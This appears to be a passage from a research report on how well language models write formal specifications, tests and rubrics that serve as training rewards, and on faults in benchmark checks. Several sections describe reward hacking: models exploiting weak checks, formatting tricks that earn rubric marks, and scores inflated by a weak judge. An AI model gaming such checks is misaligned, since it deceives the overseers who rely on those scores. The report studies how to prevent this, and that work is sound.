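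A test for the customer records would have the same fault if it required three rows with different addresses but didn't require the rows to come from the original table. A program could then pass by inventing three customers. A contract can match the reference perfectly and still omit a requirement if the reference omits it too.

### How good model-written specifications are

Wang and colleagues collected 13,716 files, each with a program, a contract and a proof, from five models and four ways of using them. Of the files that Verus accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks. The contract had to constrain something, it had to accept examples of correct behaviour and reject examples of incorrect behaviour, and Verus had to prove it equivalent to the reference.

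The examples alone exposed 23.6% of the accepted contracts as faulty. Verus could prove 63.2% of the remaining contracts equivalent to the reference. The others may still be correct, since a failed proof doesn't establish a difference and the reference itself may be wrong. For 84.1% of the contracts that the comparison flagged, the failed proof suggested that the contract was stronger than the reference, which could mean that the contract was too strong or the reference too weak. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious references and found likely defects in 36. When they added a missing guarantee to one of these, 10 of the 11 contracts that had failed against it became equivalent.

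Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, used correct programs as their standard instead of reference contracts. They ran each program on several inputs and then altered the outputs, for example by changing 7 to 8. A good specification should accept the original outputs and reject the altered ones. They applied this test to 14,936 Java program specifications that a proof checker had already accepted. Most came from language models, and the rest from two older tools.

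Of the specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition, so they did not constrain the output. About 65% accepted at least three-quarters of the correct outputs, but only 40% rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones, and 35.6% did both. The method is imperfect. Two doctoral students judged 100 of the specifications as adequate or inadequate, and its verdict matched theirs on 67.

Houdini, an older tool, shows how misleading a proof checker's approval can be. It starts with a large set of candidate rules and removes those the checker refutes. In one benchmark, the checker accepted Houdini's specifications for 94% of the tasks, more than for any language model, but the specifications were adequate for only 2% of all tasks. Because the checker never refutes a precondition, Houdini kept preconditions that contradicted one another and together excluded every valid input. A proposer rewarded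 for a moderate solve rate would gain little from such an empty specification, because every attempt would succeed. But that reward would not penalise a specification that lacks only one clause.

Better models write better specifications in some settings. Lahiri reports that GPT-4's postconditions scored much higher than GPT-3.5's. In a test on Java projects with hundreds of real bugs, model-written postconditions caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool had missed. A bug is a difference between what the code does and what its developers wanted, so each bug caught shows that the model had captured some of their intent. Some of the missed bugs may be of kinds that a condition on one function's output can't reveal.

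*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on 164 short programming problems. The share of specifications that passed all their tests ranged from 1.22% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.05% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both 2025 models. The percentages are low partly because a specification passed only if a model could prove that it accepted every correct example, and there were about 756 examples per problem. Even specifications written by experts passed that stage on only 50 of the 164 problems, compared with 46 full passes for Gemini's. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

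### Specifications that follow faulty code

All these studies gave the models correct programs or clear descriptions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested what happens when the program is wrong. They gave three models a problem from a programming contest together with a person's faulty solution, without mentioning the fault, and asked for a formal specification to check the code against the problem. A faithful specification should make the check fail. These are the results for 903 faulty programs:

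| Specification | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, so the check fails | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Wrong, but the check still fails | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Misled by the code, so the check passes | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Too weak to expose the fault, so the check passes | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Could not be classified | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Malformed | 176 | 413 | 390 |

With GPT-5.5, the check wrongly accepted 33 programs, and for 27 of them (81.82%) the specification described what the faulty code did instead of what the problem required. The shares for the other two models were 58% and 52%. GPT-5.5 had almost stopped writing specifications that were too weak, but had improved less at avoiding copying the code's mistakes, so copied mistakes made up a larger share of its failures.

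Wrong acceptances were rare, at less than 4% of the faulty programs for GPT-5.5. The larger problem is that each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs. GPT-5.5 wrote far fewer malformed specifications but hardly more faithful ones. Some of its 303 unclassified specifications may have been faithful but too complex for the researchers' method to classify. That method relied on test cases and agreed only moderately with human judgment. The models could probably do better with extended reasoning, which the researchers had switched off.

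A filter that keeps only verified specifications can favour those that copy the code. One contest problem defines a sequence of diamond shapes by adding a layer of cells at each step, and a correct solution counts the cells with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded at once. Given the problem as well, it described the layers, and the checker couldn't prove that this description agrees with the formula. The filter would discard this second specification, even though it follows the problem statement. If the formula in the code had been wrong, the copied specification would have had the same mistake and still passed.

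Pipelines that revise a solution and its check together, such as the one for DeepSeek-V3.2's artificial environments, run the same risk. An agent that sees a faulty solution while writing the check may repeat the fault in the check, so the solution passes when it should fail and be revised.

Wang and colleagues also tried a method in which the model works out what the problem requires before it sees the code, then repairs its specification for up to three rounds. With GPT-5.5, the first stage raised the number of faithful specifications from 235 to 256. The number peaked after the first repair, then fell to 251. The researchers suspect that further repairs can move a specification towards the faulty code. Repair raised the other two models' totals from 220 to 291 and from 204 to 257. By itself, working out the requirement first raised the total for the three models only from 676 to 680, though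 it still seems a sensible precaution.

### Faults in human-written checks

Established benchmarks, most of which people wrote or screened, have many faults too. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited the checks of several benchmarks for AI agents. For Agents' Last Exam, one model read each check's code to look for faults, and a second model tried to refute its findings. Where possible, the researchers then ran a counterexample. This confirmed that the checks for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong solution or rejected a right one. One task involved processing customer transactions, but its check compared only five totals. It gave full marks to a program that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

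For the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Zhang and colleagues removed one piece at a time from each correct solution. In 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of the incomplete solutions still received full marks.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro gives an idea of the human effort involved. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, for a total of 1,430 reviews. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 (27.4%). Some tests demanded details that the description didn't mention, and others checked too little. Some descriptions left out requirements that the tests enforced or pointed to the wrong behaviour. The engineers noticed missing checks more often than the agents did, choosing weak tests as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1%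 for the agents.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro after finding design flaws and leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified had been carefully screened, which helps a lot but doesn't remove every fault. Zhang and colleagues recount that 93 developers screened 1,699 candidate tasks, 68.3% of which were discarded. Other researchers later found that 26 of the 500 tasks in the final set had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

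Human-written checks can be too weak, and model-written checks can be too strong. In Agents' Last Exam, 91 of the 158 findings that survived the second model's review concerned checks that were too weak, and 29 concerned checks that were too strong. Zhang and colleagues then used their Veritas system to help GLM-5.2, an open model, write new checks for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. These checks rejected 97% of runs in which the agent had done nothing, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

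GLM-5.2 wrote these checks without seeing a solution, so it sometimes guessed details that a correct solution doesn't need to match. Misu and colleagues found mainly weak specifications, probably because the models in their experiment saw the program and had to satisfy a proof checker, which makes vague specifications more likely to pass. Making every model-written check looser or stricter would therefore fix one of these problems and worsen the other.

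### Asking people about individual tests

People can miss faults in formal specifications, which are harder to judge than a single example. In one evaluation, experts rated GPT-4's specification for common elements "strong" although it was incomplete. An automatic test in the same evaluation found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human labelling had missed.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, uses this. A model writes several candidate programs and tests, and the system looks for inputs on which the programs give different results. It then shows the user one test at a time, and she answers yes, no or undefined. When the request is to find the elements two lists share, one test has [2, 2] as the expected output for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. If she answers no, the system discards the programs that keep repeated elements. The sales manager could similarly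 reject a test that keeps Ana Ruiz's phone number from 2019, without first having to think of the rule about the newest record.

In a controlled study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written programs when they used TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. They also found the work less demanding. The effect is large, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems.

The method needs little effort per task, but a curriculum can contain thousands of tasks. If each task took three questions at 20 seconds each, 10,000 tasks would take about 167 hours. Writing reference specifications takes much longer. Yang and colleagues' experts spent several person-weeks on 164 of them. If "several" means four, each specification took about an hour, and 10,000 would take one person about five years.

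A developer could also question people about a random sample of tasks. A sample of 200 would estimate the share of unfaithful ones to within about seven percentage points, 95% of the time, and would take less than three and a half hours at a minute per task. This would show whether the other tasks needed repair, though it would not repair them.

A person approving tests can catch a misreading only when the candidate programs behave differently, and Richter and Papadakis found that ten programs often agree on the same wrong reading. When a model writes its own task, the person approving the tests also has to imagine what a future user would want.

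### Supplying documents and failure reports

A written policy can contain requirements that the person asking never mentions. *Veritas* gives the model that writes the checks a library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, banking and airline work. The model searches this library and uses only the rules that apply to the task.

In one task, an airline customer asks for a booking that uses all her free baggage allowance. As a silver member, she is entitled to one free bag on that fare, but she doesn't mention this in her request. Without the library, Claude Code wrote a check that rejected a correct booking with one free bag. With the library and the rest of Zhang and colleagues' instructions, it found a rule linking the allowance to membership, and its new check accepted the booking. A lending statute could similarly supply the duty to keep an audit trail.

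On a benchmark of airline and banking conversations, the generated checks agreed with the official ones with a Cohen's kappa of 0.787, which fell to 0.472 without the rules. Some of the rules came from the same benchmark's policy documents and other tasks, so a company's own files might match its tasks less closely. A script arranged the entries, so the main human effort was writing the original material, much of it for other purposes.

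Giving the model more information doesn't always help. *Veritas* also includes nine short principles, such as judging results instead of details that the task leaves open. When Zhang and colleagues removed these principles but kept the rules, kappa fell to 0.250, below the 0.563 of the coding agent underlying the system. The model used the extra information to write more checks, many of which rejected correct work.

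Unlike policies, failure reports can supply needs that people noticed only when something went wrong. Using them takes little extra effort, because users have already written them. Liang and colleagues based their self-play bugs on 101 such reports, but they measured the solver's skill, not whether the reports made the tasks more faithful. Like Ericsson's problem reports, these reports cover only the failures that somebody noticed.

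### Revising the reward during training

People can correct an incomplete specification as its effects appear, instead of trying to write a complete one at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend treating reward design as a continuing process. In their model, a person who regularly changes the proxy based on the current state of the world can gain utility even under pessimistic assumptions about the machine.

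The nine units of effort from the earlier example show why. The manager's utility is again the sum of the square roots of the effort spent on correct rows, speed and the audit trail. Suppose the first program puts seven units into the rows and one into each of the other qualities. The manager sees this and rewards only speed and the audit trail, and in each round the solver moves two units from the rows to these two qualities:

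| Round | Effort on rows, speed and trail | Manager's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7, 1, 1 | 4.65 |
| 1 | 5, 2, 2 | 5.06 |
| 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 5.20 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 4 | 5.00 |
| If training continues to the end | 0, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.24 |

The reward doesn't include correct rows, but it still helps for two rounds. The manager keeps that gain if she then changes the reward, but she ends up worse off than at the start if she doesn't look again. She can also correct only what she sees, so if she never examined the audit trail, she would have no reason to add it.

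Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result is theoretical and gives no estimate of how much human work this takes. A training experiment gives some idea of when a revision might be due. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical and scientific questions, using rubrics and a weaker judging model. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The weaker judge's medical score kept rising, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to an average of 50.4%.

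People could replace the stronger judge in some of these checks. They could probably detect the fall in science from a few dozen answers per check, but they would need many hundreds to detect the three-point fall in medicine. After noticing a decline, they would still have to work out which criterion to change.

### Repairs without people

Some methods improve specifications automatically, much as repairing artificial websites improved training tasks. Misu and colleagues gave coding agents feedback from the researchers' own measure, which showed whether the precondition or postcondition was at fault and whether it was wrong or merely weak. The share of tasks with an adequate specification rose by 3 to 16 percentage points. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on another. Only three of the six comparisons were statistically significant,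 and tasks took up to 2.2 times as long.

This feedback can add a missing clause about the output, but it relies on a program known to be correct. In a self-written task, the only program available may be the proposer's own. The feedback would then make the specification match that program, including any mistakes in it.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use deliberately bad answers to find gaps in model-written rubrics. Their method, RubricArmor, works in rounds:

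1. An attacking model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but contains a serious flaw.
2. One judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and another confirms that the flaw is real and serious.
3. A repair model changes the rubric so that the answer loses marks.
4. A reviewing model checks that the new rubric catches the flaw and preserves the other valid criteria.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without a change. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name, and the repaired one also checks the location.

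Across nine sets of paired answers, the rubric scored the better answer higher in 77.09% of pairs, up from 70.11%. The share reached 71.69% when the attacker described possible flaws without writing an answer, so the concrete examples helped. Yang and colleagues also trained three small models on the rubrics, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other automatic methods.

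RubricArmor can restore requirements that a model left out of a rubric but can detect when a bad answer violates them. The rubric for the manager's note to her staff, for example, doesn't mention privacy. An attacker could write a note that includes a customer's phone number, the judge would probably flag it, and the repair would add a criterion. But if the note says that the program keeps the oldest record, the judge has no information showing that this office wants the newest. The researchers acknowledge that the judge's errors can carry over into the rubric.

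*Rubric Dropout* leaves the rubric unchanged but randomly ignores some of its criteria at each training step, typically 30% to 50%. All answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. This is meant to reduce the reward for tricks. For example, a model might learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary because this earns the mark for being well organised, whatever the content. With dropout, the trick earns nothing at the steps that ignore this criterion.

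Suppose one answer scores 2 points above its group's average because of a single criterion, and another is also 2 points ahead but gains 0.5 points on each of four criteria. If training ignores each criterion with probability f, an answer's lead has the following average and variance, where dₖ is its lead on criterion k:

average = (1 − f)(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

variance = f(1 − f)(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

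With f = 0.5, both answers lead by 1 point on average. The standard deviation of the lead is 1 for the first answer and 0.5 for the second, so an advantage that depends on one criterion gives a noisier signal than one spread across several. The researchers offer this as an intuition about why dropout works, not an established explanation.

Dropout raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Peak scores hardly changed, so dropout mainly slowed the later decline. Repeated criteria can weaken the effect. If two criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being ignored, the requirement is ignored at only 25% of the steps. Dropping similar criteria together solves this and improved the results further.

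This method can protect qualities that the rubric already lists, especially those that take more effort to satisfy than using a standard phrase or layout, but it can't restore a quality the rubric omits, such as privacy in the rubric for the manager's note.
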